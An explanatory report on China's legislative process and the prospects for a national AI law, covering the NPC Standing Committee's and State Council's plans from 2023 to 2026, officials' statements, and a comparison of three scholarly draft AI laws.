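# China's NPC Standing Committee and the path toward a national AI law

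## Who makes national laws in China, and how would an AI bill pass?

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through binding rules on particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content, but as of November 2026 it has no national statute devoted to the technology. Official legislative plans have referred to AI legislation in changing terms since 2023. Chinese scholars have meanwhile published full drafts of an AI law and debated whether the country needs one. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress is the body most likely to pass such a law, and how it works determines how much weight to give a line in a plan or an official's remark.

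### The institutions

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, has close to 3,000 delegates and meets in full once a year, in March. Between those meetings, the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC) does most of the lawmaking. In 2022 it had about 170 members and usually met every two months, according to *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC* (Wei, 2022). The Legislation Law (*中华人民共和国立法法*, National People's Congress, 2023) divides lawmaking between the two bodies. The full NPC makes "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and the organs of the state. The NPCSC makes the other statutes and may amend parts of the NPC's own. The NPCSC would normally be the body to pass an AI law that regulates companies and agencies.

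The Council of Chairpersons, a small leadership group inside the NPCSC, controls what the committee discusses. It approves the legislative plans, sets the agenda of each session, and can submit bills itself. The State Council, China's cabinet, drafts and submits many bills. The supreme court, the supreme procuratorate (the top prosecutor's office), the Central Military Commission, the National Commission of Supervision (the state anti-corruption body) and the NPC's special committees can also submit bills, as can any group of ten NPCSC members.

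Ordinary delegates have a weaker route, in which thirty of them can jointly propose a bill to the full NPC. In 2025 delegates proposed 268 bills, which went to the special committees for study. Many of the committees' replies, which Changhao reviews in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, amount to recommending more research and a proposal "at the appropriate time". The committees had no meaningful news on the AI law, a recurring request.

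The Communist Party leads this process, and Article 3 of the Legislation Law makes that a principle of lawmaking. Under a Party decision reported by China Daily (2014), any legislation involving important institutional or policy changes must go to the Party's Central Committee for discussion and decision. Since the reform era, the Party has led legislation mainly through its Party group inside the NPCSC, according to *党领导立法的组织演变* (赵, 2021), a history of how the Party organises its control of legislation. In November 2021, for example, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, agreed in principle to the Party group's report on the draft revision of the Company Law. The NPCSC gave the bill its first reading the next month, according to the NPC Constitution and Law Committee's *关于《中华人民共和国公司法（修订草案）》修改情况的汇报* (2023). By the time the public sees a major bill, Party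 leaders have probably already approved its outline. An AI law that rearranged the powers of several ministries would very likely need the same approval.

### The Legislative Affairs Commission

Most NPCSC members serve part-time. The Legislative Affairs Commission (LAC, 法工委) does the full-time legal work. It has a professional staff of more than 200 people, nearly all of them unelected civil servants. *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (Fan 2018) is the fullest account in English, and the website NPC Observer updated it in 2025.

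The LAC's influence starts with the legislative plans, which it drafts. It collects proposals from Party and state bodies, provincial congresses, scholars and the public. Sponsors must show that a law is necessary and feasible, and institutions must also specify who will draft the bill, who will introduce it and on what schedule. The LAC then ranks the remaining projects by how urgent and ready they are. A former deputy director told NPC Observer that this process involves repeatedly balancing competing interests, and named the banks as one of the strong players.

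The LAC also drafts almost all the bills that the Council of Chairpersons submits, and it gets involved early when other bodies draft bills. The Legislation Law allows the LAC or a special committee to organise the drafting of important laws that are comprehensive, affect the overall situation or are foundational. A general AI law would arguably fit that description, so a ministry would not have to draft it.

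Once a bill is before the NPCSC, the LAC's most important relationship is with the NPC Constitution and Law Committee. Only that committee may compile everyone's comments and submit a revised text to the legislature. But it had nineteen members in July 2025, eleven of them full-time by Fan's count, and it has no support staff of its own. The LAC therefore sorts the comments and recommends amendments. NPCSC members receive the LAC's summaries of public submissions, never the originals, and some Chinese scholars worry that this lets LAC staff filter out unwelcome views.

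Public pressure sometimes changes draft laws. In 2023, a draft on public-order offences would have punished speech or clothing "hurtful to the feelings of the Chinese people". People submitted almost 126,000 comments, the LAC promised to study them, and later drafts omitted the wording.

Since 2019 the LAC has also spoken for the legislature. Its spokespersons are the heads of its Research Office and Legislative Planning Office. They hold a press conference a few days before each regular session, where they summarise the bills on the agenda and report on public comments.

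Observers read articles and remarks by LAC officials closely because these officials often draft the plans or the bills, or work closely with those who do. But the LAC cannot submit a bill or approve a plan, and it cannot issue binding orders in its own name. An official's article for or against an AI law does not commit the Council of Chairpersons or the Party leadership.

The LAC's other non-binding opinions have had mixed success. When it finds that a lower-level regulation conflicts with national law, the issuing body has always eventually complied, partly because the NPCSC could annul the regulation. Courts, however, have repeatedly ignored the LAC's answers to questions about what a statute means, which are not backed by a similar threat. Its officials' views on future legislation likewise carry weight only to the extent that people higher up support them.

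### From a plan to a presidential order

A bill normally begins as an entry in a plan. The NPCSC's five-year plan, dated September 2023, has three categories, the first of which lists bills due for review within the current term. Party leaders approve this plan before the Council of Chairpersons does. LAC deputy director Huang Wei said in a briefing that the NPCSC had completed 58 of the 79 first-category projects by May 2026 (summarised in GMT8 Press, *The 2026 legislative work plan, including the drafting of financial laws*, 2026).

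The NPC Standing Committee's annual plan, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), is more specific. Its top group has 15 bills for continued review, which were already before the legislature. Three of them, including the Ecological Environment Code, had passed by the time the Council of Chairpersons revised the plan in April. The second group has 19 bills for first review during the year.

The plan also lists preparatory items (预备审议项目), which include AI legislation. The relevant bodies are to continue research and drafting on these items, with review to be scheduled as circumstances allow (视情安排审议), so there is no set date or guarantee of a reading.

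The NPCSC does not follow the plan's tiers strictly. The amendment to the Lawyers Law was only a preparatory item in April, but the NPCSC gave it a second review in August. The revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law, which was on none of the three lists, had its second review at the same session, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). The plan also has an open clause for bills that carry out Party decisions in fields such as national security and "new quality productive forces", the Party's phrase for growth led by advanced technology. An AI bill could plausibly be added under that clause.

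Inclusion in a legislative plan can also be a weak sign that a bill is coming soon. The Social Assistance Law was in every five-year legislative plan from 2003, but the State Council did not submit a bill until 2025 (NPC Observer, 2025).

Drafting follows planning and is often the longest stage. If the State Council sponsors the bill, a ministry or the State Council's own legal office prepares the text, and the State Council has to approve it before submitting it. The State Council keeps its own annual legislative plan, and the Legislation Law requires the bills in it to align with the NPCSC's plans. The sponsor must submit a full draft and an explanation of why the law is needed and how the drafters dealt with major disagreements. The Council of Chairpersons can then put the bill on the agenda, refer it to a special committee first, or suggest that the sponsor rework it.

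A bill normally goes through three readings. At the first, the sponsor explains the bill and members discuss it in small groups. At the second, the Constitution and Law Committee reports what it has changed and which issues remain. At the third, the committee presents the results of its review. Two readings are enough if there is broad agreement. One is enough for a narrow bill or a partial amendment if there is broad agreement or the matter is urgent.

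Between readings, the NPCSC publishes the draft for comment, generally for at least 30 days, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. Revision can be extensive. For a law on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, the LAC sent the draft to central departments, local congresses and universities, and staff and committee members visited provinces including Hebei and Hainan. The NPC Constitution and Law Committee then reviewed the draft article by article on 4 June 2026 and discussed it again on 16 June, according to its *关于《中华人民共和国检察公益诉讼法（草案）》修改情况的说明* (2026).

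To pass, a bill needs the votes of a majority of all NPCSC members, not just those present. The President then signs an order promulgating the law. If disagreement over whether a law is necessary or feasible stalls a bill for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end the review.

### How fast a listed bill can move

The law against cross-border corruption completed this whole route on 6 November 2026. It entered the five-year plan as a first-category project in September 2023. In July 2024 a Central Committee plenum included it in a resolution on reform, as China Daily's *Legislation set to bolster cross-border anti-graft efforts* (2024) reported. The NPCSC's 2026 plan then listed it for first review.

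The National Commission of Supervision submitted the draft law against cross-border corruption, so it did not need the State Council's approval. On 18 August the Council of Chairpersons put the bill on the agenda of the late-August session (Xinhua, *Top legislature to review draft law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). The bill had its first reading on 25 August (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 25 August 2026).

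Public comment ran from 28 August to 26 September, exactly the 30-day minimum. The legislature's website received 1,263 comments from 268 submissions, and local outreach offices sent in over 1,000 more. These figures are from an LAC press conference on 30 October, as reported by the business outlet Yicai in *反跨境腐败法草案将二审，拟加强保护商业秘密和个人隐私等* (安, 2026). The revised draft added protection for trade secrets and personal information, and required Chinese companies with cross-border business to set up compliance staff in proportion to their size and risks.

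The draft law against cross-border corruption had its second reading on 2 November (孙 and 胡, *人大常委会丨反跨境腐败法草案二审稿充实反跨境腐败工作原则*, 2026). Two days later, the Council of Chairpersons heard a report on further changes and sent the text back to the session (Xinhua, *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations*, 2026). The NPCSC adopted it on 6 November, and President Xi Jinping signed the order (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 6 November 2026). The law took effect immediately.

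The bill took almost three years to get from the five-year plan to a first reading, then another 73 days to be adopted. So a bill's absence from the NPCSC's agenda is a poor guide to how soon it could pass once a sponsor has a finished text and the Party's backing.

The corruption law passed quickly, though, after only two readings, which suggests that few major disagreements were left by then. The law on prosecutors' lawsuits passed on the same day, but its first reading had been seven sessions earlier. An AI bill would affect many ministries and a large industry, and might well need three readings. With sessions about two months apart, there would be at least four months between the first and the last.

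### What a statute can do that other rules cannot

Chinese law has ranks, and a lower text may not contradict a higher one. The Legislation Law arranges them under the constitution as follows.

| Type | Who makes it | Position and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (法律) | NPC or NPCSC | Overrides everything below it |
| State Council regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Overrides local regulations and departmental rules |
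| Local regulation (地方性法规) | Provincial and city congresses | Applies only in its own area |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and agencies | Must implement a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order |

Local regulations and departmental rules have no fixed ranking. If they conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council can decide in favour of the local regulation, but it must ask the NPCSC to rule if it favours the departmental rule.

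Chinese law requires a statute for some matters, including crimes and their punishment, detention, the expropriation of private property and the basic rules of civil law. A new criminal offence for misusing AI would therefore have to come from the legislature.

Departmental rules are much weaker. A ministry cannot use them to add to citizens' or companies' duties, or to enlarge its own powers, without a basis in a higher legal text. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the only penalties a ministry can create on its own are warnings, public criticism and fines within a limit the State Council sets, while a statute can create much heavier ones.

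A dedicated statute can also settle which agency is responsible for what. Li Rong, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, told 安's outlet that a dedicated corruption law would clarify each department's duties and help departments coordinate. This argument has limits for AI, because the State Council could do much of this by regulation, including dividing work among its own ministries. But it could not use regulations to create crimes or to bind the legislature and the courts to new basic principles.

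China's main AI rules sit near the bottom of this ranking. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, worked with other agencies to issue departmental rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since 2022), deep synthesis, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media (2023), and generative AI services (2023). It issued the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content by notice, so strictly speaking they rank one step lower. Statutes cover AI mainly through laws on related subjects, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which gained an article on AI in 2025. The regulator has continued to add lower-tier rules. In April 2026 it published draft measures on digital virtual humans, which appear in Han Kun Law Offices' monthly list of new rules, *新法规目录* (2026).

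## What have official plans said about an AI law since 2023?

The State Council named a "draft AI Law" (人工智能法草案) in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, both times in the lower, preparatory tier, and has not named one since. The NPCSC has never named an AI law in its plans, but since September 2023 it has referred to legislation on the "healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展), which could cover one statute, several statutes or amendments to existing laws. In 2026 the State Council began to promise "comprehensive" legislation, without naming anyone to draft it.

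| Plan | Date | Where AI appears | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council 2023 | Released 6 June 2023 | Preparatory list | "Draft AI Law" (人工智能法草案) |
| NPCSC five-year plan | Released 7 September 2023 | Closing clause of the first category, outside the 130 numbered projects | "Healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展) |
| NPCSC 2024 | Released 8 May 2024 | Preparatory items, as a topic | "Healthy development of AI" |
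| State Council 2024 | Released 9 May 2024 | Preparatory list | "Draft AI Law" |
| NPCSC 2025 | Revised 18 April 2025 | Preparatory items, as a topic | "Healthy development of AI" |
| State Council 2025 | Released 14 May 2025 | Main text only, not in the list of projects | "Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作) |
| NPCSC 2026 | Released 11 May 2026 | Preparatory items, as a topic | "Healthy development of AI" |
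| State Council 2026 | Released 11 May 2026 | Preamble only, not in the list of projects | Faster "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development |

### The named draft of 2023 and 2024

On 6 June 2023, the State Council released its first plan to mention an AI law (State Council, 2023). The annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, first lists 17 bills for submission to the NPCSC and names a drafting body for each. The draft AI Law is in a second group of 34 bills that the State Council was only preparing to submit (预备提请), and the annex names no drafting body for any of them.

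Some press coverage missed the distinction. Two days after the release, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said the NPCSC would receive a draft for review that year. The NPCSC did not receive one, but the State Council had not promised that it would.

The NPCSC's five-year plan followed in September. Its 130 numbered projects include a Digital Economy Promotion Law and a cybercrime law, but no AI law. AI appears in a clause at the end of the first category, which covers any legislation that the Party leadership's decisions may require in fields such as defence, national security and AI, with review "at the appropriate time" (适时安排审议) (NPC Observer 2023, full translation). The clause allows for new laws, amendments, repeals, interpretations and NPCSC decisions, so it did not require a separate AI statute, but it let Party leaders bring an AI bill forward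 at any point in the term. The NPCSC put data ownership and internet governance in the third category, for topics not yet ready for legislation.

In May 2024 the NPC Standing Committee and the State Council released their annual plans a day apart and described AI differently. The Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024) lists the healthy development of AI among its preparatory items, in a sentence that also covers tax and online governance. NPC Observer (2024) counted 23 titled "backup projects" in that tier and treated AI separately, as one of several topics without a bill title. The State Council's plan had 21 draft laws for submission, according to its *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024). Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that the draft AI Law was again only a preparatory project.

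Preparatory items can advance quickly: twelve of the bills on the NPCSC's 2024 preparatory list had moved up to the review lists by the 2025 plan. Even a topic mentioned without a bill title can do so. The 2024 sentence on AI also mentioned a "comprehensive" law on finance, and a year later the NPCSC had scheduled a Financial Law for first review and the State Council had assigned four financial agencies to draft it. AI has not advanced in three annual plans, which suggests that work on a bill has gone more slowly or met more disagreement.

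### Did China scrap the law in 2025?

The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) kept AI's healthy development among the preparatory items. The State Council changed the wording in its own plan, issued with the *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025). The plan is dated 4 May, and Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025) reported its release on 14 May. Its annex lists 16 bills with drafting bodies and 25 preparatory bills, but not the draft AI Law. The only remaining reference is a sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture: "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI".

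Commentators often say that China scrapped the AI law at this point and regulated AI through the Cybersecurity Law instead. In *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, an article on an AI auditing company's website, Werner (2025) called that year's Cybersecurity Law amendments a "strategic shift" away from a standalone AI law.

This account is right that the named bill disappeared. The change was probably a downgrade, since a "draft AI Law" is a single statute and "legislative work" could take many forms. But in the same plan, the State Council told its departments to continue the work and to keep studying projects that are not on the list. The published version is also marked as abridged (本文有删减), so a project's absence from it is weaker evidence than it seems that the project was dropped.

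The NPCSC had been using the new phrase since 2023. The State Council may simply have adopted the legislature's wording, though it gave no reason in the plan.

The Cybersecurity Law amendment is a poor substitute for an AI law, and its timing does not suggest that it replaced one. The NPCSC put the amendment in the first category of its five-year plan in September 2023 and scheduled it for first review in both 2024 and 2025, so the project was well under way while the State Council still listed a draft AI Law. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reports that the amendment LAC spokesperson Wang Xiang presented in October 2025 included changes to legal liability and personal data protection alongside the new AI provisions.

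In December 2025, two months after the Cybersecurity Law amendment passed, the NPCSC's Council of Chairpersons approved in principle a 2026 plan that still included AI legislation. In his March 2026 review of the year's work, *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, NPCSC chairman Zhao Leji described the amendment as a measure on accountability, data security and personal information, without mentioning AI (Zhao, 2026). In the same report, he promised further research on AI legislation.

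The State Council's 2025 plan used almost the same wording for outward investment (推进对外投资立法) as for AI, again with no entry in the annex. A year later, the annex listed regulations on outward investment and named three drafting bodies. A project can therefore go from a vague mention to a firm listing within a year. However, outward investment was listed as a State Council regulation, not a law, and the 2025 wording on AI also left open the possibility of a regulation.

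In 2025 the State Council replaced a named but unscheduled AI bill with an open-ended task, and the NPCSC changed nothing, so it is too strong to say the bill was "scrapped."

### The plans of May 2026

The State Council and the NPCSC both released their 2026 plans on 11 May. Xinhua's summary, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), did not mention AI, but the State Council's preamble went further than before. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the passage as "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated". The same sentence also covers better rules on shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarised the passage similarly.

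The word "comprehensive" is the important addition. It most naturally refers to a general law covering the whole field, because the State Council dealt separately with rules for particular elements and uses.

Despite this ambition, the annex has no AI law among its 14 draft laws with assigned drafting bodies, which range from the Financial Law to an amendment of the Customs Law. The 28 bills on the preparatory list do not include one either, though the State Council had put an AI law on that list in 2023 and 2024. None of the 24 regulations that the State Council planned to make or revise is about AI. An AI bill could still be added under the annex's last part, which leaves room for urgent projects to develop "new productive forces" and for any others that the Party's Central Committee or the State Council assigns.

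The NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC) still listed AI as a preparatory item, for review only "as circumstances allow". It has changed the surrounding wording each year, from "online governance" to "illegal acts online" in 2025 and "online violence" in 2026, but has kept the phrase on AI the same. By May 2026, the State Council wanted faster work on a comprehensive law, but the NPCSC had not indicated when it would review one.

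### What officials promised in 2026

Zhao's report of 9 March is the legislature's most authoritative statement of the year. Zhao promised that the NPCSC would "formulate" or "revise" a long list of named laws, but promised only to "strengthen legislative research" (加强立法研究) on AI. The previous year's report had also promised more research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data (Cao, 2025, *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields*). NPCSC member Xu Anbiao told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a difficult problem for the whole world.

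Three days after Zhao spoke, Justice Minister He Rong promised to accelerate research on legislation for AI and the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and other low-flying aircraft. He Rong also promised to introduce regulations on airspace management within the year (Xinhua, *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026). The Ministry of Justice plans the State Council's legislative work and drafts many bills or organises their drafting. Only the airspace regulations had a date, and it was not firm, since two months later the State Council put them in the preparatory part of its plan.

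On 27 May, Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng promised to speed up "research and advancement" (研究推进) of comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026). This brought the ministry's language closer to the new plan. Wu may still have been slightly more cautious than the plan, since neither English version of the State Council's sentence contains the word "research".

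The name "AI Law" (人工智能法) reappeared on 31 July, when Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised to speed up the law's legislative process. This appears to be the clearest official reference to a single statute since the 2024 plan, but the evidence is a brief Securities Times report, *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026), which paraphrases Jiang and puts the remark at the end of a list of industrial priorities. Jiang did not say what stage the law had reached, and the NPCSC had no AI bill before it.

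On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster progress on "foundational, comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法) for AI. Wang is deputy head of the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), the legislation would provide the "four beams and eight pillars" (四梁八柱), a stock phrase for a system's main framework. Wang also promised faster work on rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, along with safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Most of this restated the State Council's May plan.

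The word "foundational" was new. It may matter for who drafts the bill, because it is one of the terms the Legislation Law uses for laws whose drafting the LAC or an NPC special committee may organise. Wang may have had that provision in mind, or may just have wanted to stress the law's importance. The NDRC did not announce that either body would organise the drafting.

The State Council's agencies became more definite, moving from "research" in March to "foundational, comprehensive legislation" in November. But they do not control the NPCSC's agenda, and its chairman, Zhao, had promised only research.

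None of the plans or statements up to 3 November 2026 came with an official draft, a drafting body or a date for a first reading. It is unclear which institution would lead. The Justice Ministry and the NDRC have both spoken about the law, while Geopolitechs described the legislature as responsible for drafting it. The State Council's 2025 plan allows the Justice Ministry to organise the drafting of major, urgent projects that Party leaders consider especially important, but does not mention AI as one of them.

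After hearing a speech by the head of the LAC's Research Office in July 2024, Geopolitechs estimated that an AI law was at least two to three years away. More than two years later, China still has no such law.

### Bills from NPC delegates

NPC delegates have been more specific about what they want. Their 2025 proposal, as Werner summarised it, would have increased public funding for AI and sorted AI practices and systems into four groups: prohibited, high-risk, posing transparency risks, and low-risk. It also covered ethical assessments, international cooperation and legal liability. The proposal came from individual delegates and had no more official standing than their other bills, although Werner's headline attributed it to the National People's Congress as a whole.

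These bills have produced little visible progress on AI. Zhao reported that the committees had reviewed all 269 bills from the 2025 session. Of the legislative projects in those bills, 27 had become law or reached the legislature for review, and 50 were in an annual or five-year plan. An AI law could at best be among the 50, and the NPCSC had put AI in its five-year plan well before the 2025 session.

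No NPC committee has publicly taken up the delegates' AI bills the way the Agriculture and Rural Affairs Committee took up their agriculture bills. Delegates submitted three bills that year for an agricultural insurance law and eight to revise the law on farm machinery. Changhao reported that the committee did its own field research, concluded that both projects were necessary and promised to push for a place in the 2026 plan. "Agricultural support and promotion" (农业保障促进) then appeared in that plan's preparatory tier, in the same sentence as AI.

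## What would the scholars' drafts put into an AI law?

Three groups of Chinese academics have published full drafts of an AI law, none of which has official standing. The drafts differ most on whether a company should need permission before it builds a risky system. The draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, would require permits from a new national AI office. The draft from a group around Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, would leave supervision to existing ministries, put extra duties on "critical AI" and exempt free open-source AI. Zhejiang University's draft would judge each system by whether its abilities suit its task.

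### The drafters and their links to government

Zhou Hui of CASS leads the team behind the oldest draft, the Model AI Law. Version 1.0, which has 73 articles, appeared in August 2023, two months after the State Council first listed an AI law. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) gives the full text in Chinese and English. Version 2.0 followed in April 2024 and version 3.0 on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025). MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that version 2.0's drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. Those advisers are the closest known link between any of the three drafts and official lawmaking.

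The second draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, is by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) and was published on 16 March 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it. Six of its seven drafters are university academics. The other, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Global Times reported that Zhang was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

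Zhejiang University released its "expert draft 1.0" on 24 September 2026. The team spent almost half a year on it and cut the text from 174 articles to 99, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The drafters visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou, as well as leading internet firms, and exchanged views with unnamed ministries. They also worked on two bills for the city of Hangzhou at the same time, so their ideas may reach local law well before national law.

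### How each draft picks out risky systems

The CASS draft relies on a "negative list" (负面清单), a published catalogue of AI products and services that need a permit. The new National AI Office would write the list, weighing how important a system is to the economy and society and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it. These criteria closely follow the Data Security Law's test for classifying data, and they suit systems that outsiders might hijack better than systems that go wrong by themselves.

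A company would need the permit before developing or selling a listed system. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must show that it has specialist staff, quality controls, ethics review and an emergency plan. The office has 45 days to decide and can take ten more. If a technical improvement or a new group of users changes the system's risks, the company has to apply again, which could be a heavy burden for a developer that updates its models every few months. Providers of unlisted systems only have to file basic information and a safety self-assessment within ten working days of launch.

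Zhang and colleagues' draft would not require a general permit of this kind, although companies would still need any licence required by another law or State Council regulation. Its "critical AI" category covers systems used in critical information infrastructure, systems that significantly affect people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models on which others build applications) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The draft gives no figures for these thresholds, and regulators would set the standards and adjust them as the technology changes.

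A provider would have seven working days to register after regulators tell it that its system is critical. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to set up a security department and name a responsible person. They would also have to assess risks at least once a year, disclose those risks to users and keep an emergency plan.

Both CASS and Zhang's group sort systems into categories. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads Zhejiang University's Digital Rule of Law Institute, told Red Star News that a category is not enough to decide whether a system can safely do a particular job. Sun's draft therefore grades three things separately:

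- **Capability (能)** has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. It depends on the system's autonomy, its access to tools, how long it can run continuously and its power to change digital or physical surroundings.
- **Cognitive maturity (智)** also has four levels. It covers accuracy, robustness, explainability, the ability to notice abnormal inputs, and the conditions for a human to take over.
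- **The task (事)** has low, general or high impact. Tasks involving life and health, personal freedom, jobs, education, courts or public safety are presumed to be high-impact.

In this theory, risk comes from a mismatch between a system's abilities and the job it is given. Sun's example is a system that can act continuously but cannot reliably recognise abnormal situations, used in a job where people's safety is at stake. Developers would have to assess the fit for a specific version, use and environment, and reassess it after changes. Some uses would be banned whatever their grade.

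### Regulators, liability and copyright

Red Star News focuses on the Zhejiang draft's grading system and does not describe the draft's regulator or fines. The other two drafts compare as follows.

| Point | CASS version 1.0 | Zhang draft |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Automated systems with some autonomy that serve particular goals and influence physical or virtual surroundings | Technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour, including content generation |
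| Who is covered | Developers, providers and users, including those abroad who affect China | The same groups, but not personal use, scientific research or free open-source AI; separate military rules |
| Regulator | A National AI Office | Existing departments, under a coordination mechanism |
| Training on copyrighted data | No specific rule | Allowed without permission or payment, under conditions |
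| Civil liability | After a breach of duty, the company must prove it was not at fault | The company must prove this only for critical AI |
| Highest company fine | 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% |

The choice of regulator may be the hardest part to enact. A National AI Office would need Party leaders' backing because it would take the lead on AI regulation, which the internet regulator, the industry ministry and others now share. Zhang's group avoids a dispute over who leads, but companies might then have to deal with several regulators applying their own rules.

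Both drafts place most duties on developers and providers. The CASS draft, as translated by DigiChina, requires safety testing before release, records of risk management, and an audit by each provider at least every two years. The draft from Zhang's group requires a risk assessment before release and labels on AI-generated content. It would also let people reject a decision made solely by AI and have it redone with human involvement, and bar employers from dismissing workers based solely on AI. The CASS draft gives people affected by AI decisions fewer rights, but it lets users demand an explanation and complain if it is unreasonable. Users have fewer specific duties, though Zhang's group would ban them from using social bots to manipulate opinion about products and require them to disclose when a work they want to protect is mainly AI-generated.

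Zhang's group proposes the clearest rule on training data. A developer could use copyrighted material if the use differs from the material's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer would have to credit the source conspicuously, which could be difficult for a model trained on billions of web pages. CASS version 1.0 contains only a promise to explore intellectual property rules suited to AI. The Zhejiang draft also addresses whether companies may train models on an illustrator's work without permission, according to 财新's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026).

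In a later opinion, dated 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court instructed courts applying existing law to hold AI companies and users liable only if they were at fault, unless a statute provides for strict liability or a presumption of fault. Sun Haoliang, a legal scholar at Northwest University of Political Science and Law, quotes the rule in *规则转译* (2026). Either draft, if enacted, would create an exception to this fault rule and make it easier for some injured people to win compensation.

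On industrial policy, the two drafts differ mainly in emphasis. The CASS draft has eight articles on supporting AI and Zhang's has 18. Both provide for public computing power, shared public data and preference for safe AI products in government procurement. Zhang's draft adds tax credits, dedicated research funding and encouragement for AI insurance. Both drafts would also let companies test products under supervision with reduced liability, and reduce penalties for companies with effective compliance systems.

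### What changed between the CASS versions

Each revision has kept the negative list, but the draft law has become friendlier to industry. Version 2.0 still required permits for listed systems and filing for the rest. According to Zhou, Cao and colleagues in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, version 3.0 has several features that the 2023 text lacked, including a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI, tax incentives for small and medium-sized firms, incentives for open-source work, and protection for whistleblowers. Ethics review would now cover a system's whole life cycle, and the state would have to check whether new and existing policies still suit the technology.

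These changes partly answer the main criticism of the draft, that it gives one agency too much control too early. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the CASS model as centralised and precautionary, and contrast it with the flexible, tiered approach of Zhang's group. Several of the paper's authors also worked on version 3.0, so their description is not an opponent's exaggeration.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the list, because companies would know in advance which products need approval. Version 1.0 would require the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect. 张心宇 (2025), in *人工智能负面清单管理模式的功能定位和实现路径*, identifies a conflict between AI's uncertain risks and the need for predictable law. The list would provide that predictability only while it stayed fairly stable, and the regulator would be free to revise it. Safe harbours and tax breaks would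 not remove the main burden on a company with a listed product, which is having to wait for a permit.

### One open-weight model under the three drafts

Suppose a Chinese company trains a powerful general-purpose model, partly on copyrighted books. It publishes the model's weights for free, which are the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify the model. It also sells access to it online. A start-up uses the weights to build a medical advice app, and bad advice from the app injures a patient.

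Version 1.0 of the CASS draft has no exemption for open-source models, and it counts anyone who offers AI to the public as a provider, even if they offer it for free. If the negative list covers models of this size, which seems likely, the company needs a permit before development starts. Without one, it could be fined up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. If the model is not on the list, the company files its information after release.

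Foundation model developers would have special duties. They would have to set up a mainly external body to supervise the model's development, publish an annual social responsibility report and stop serving other developers who seriously break the law. A company could meet the last duty by cutting off paying customers, but it could not withdraw weights that people had already downloaded.

The injured patient could claim against the start-up, and also against the company if it had neglected its own duties, for example by skipping safety tests. A company that had breached its duties would have to prove that it was not at fault. Version 3.0's safe harbour and open-source provisions might reduce the company's liability. Version 1.0 would leave the company's use of the books to ordinary copyright law.

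Article 95 of the draft by Zhang's group excludes "free and open-source AI" from the law. If open weights count as open source, publishing a model's weights would not trigger registration, a risk assessment or a fine. The draft does not define the term, and many companies release weights without the training data or code. Read literally, the exclusion would also remove the draft's copyright exemption for training free models, which the drafters probably did not intend.

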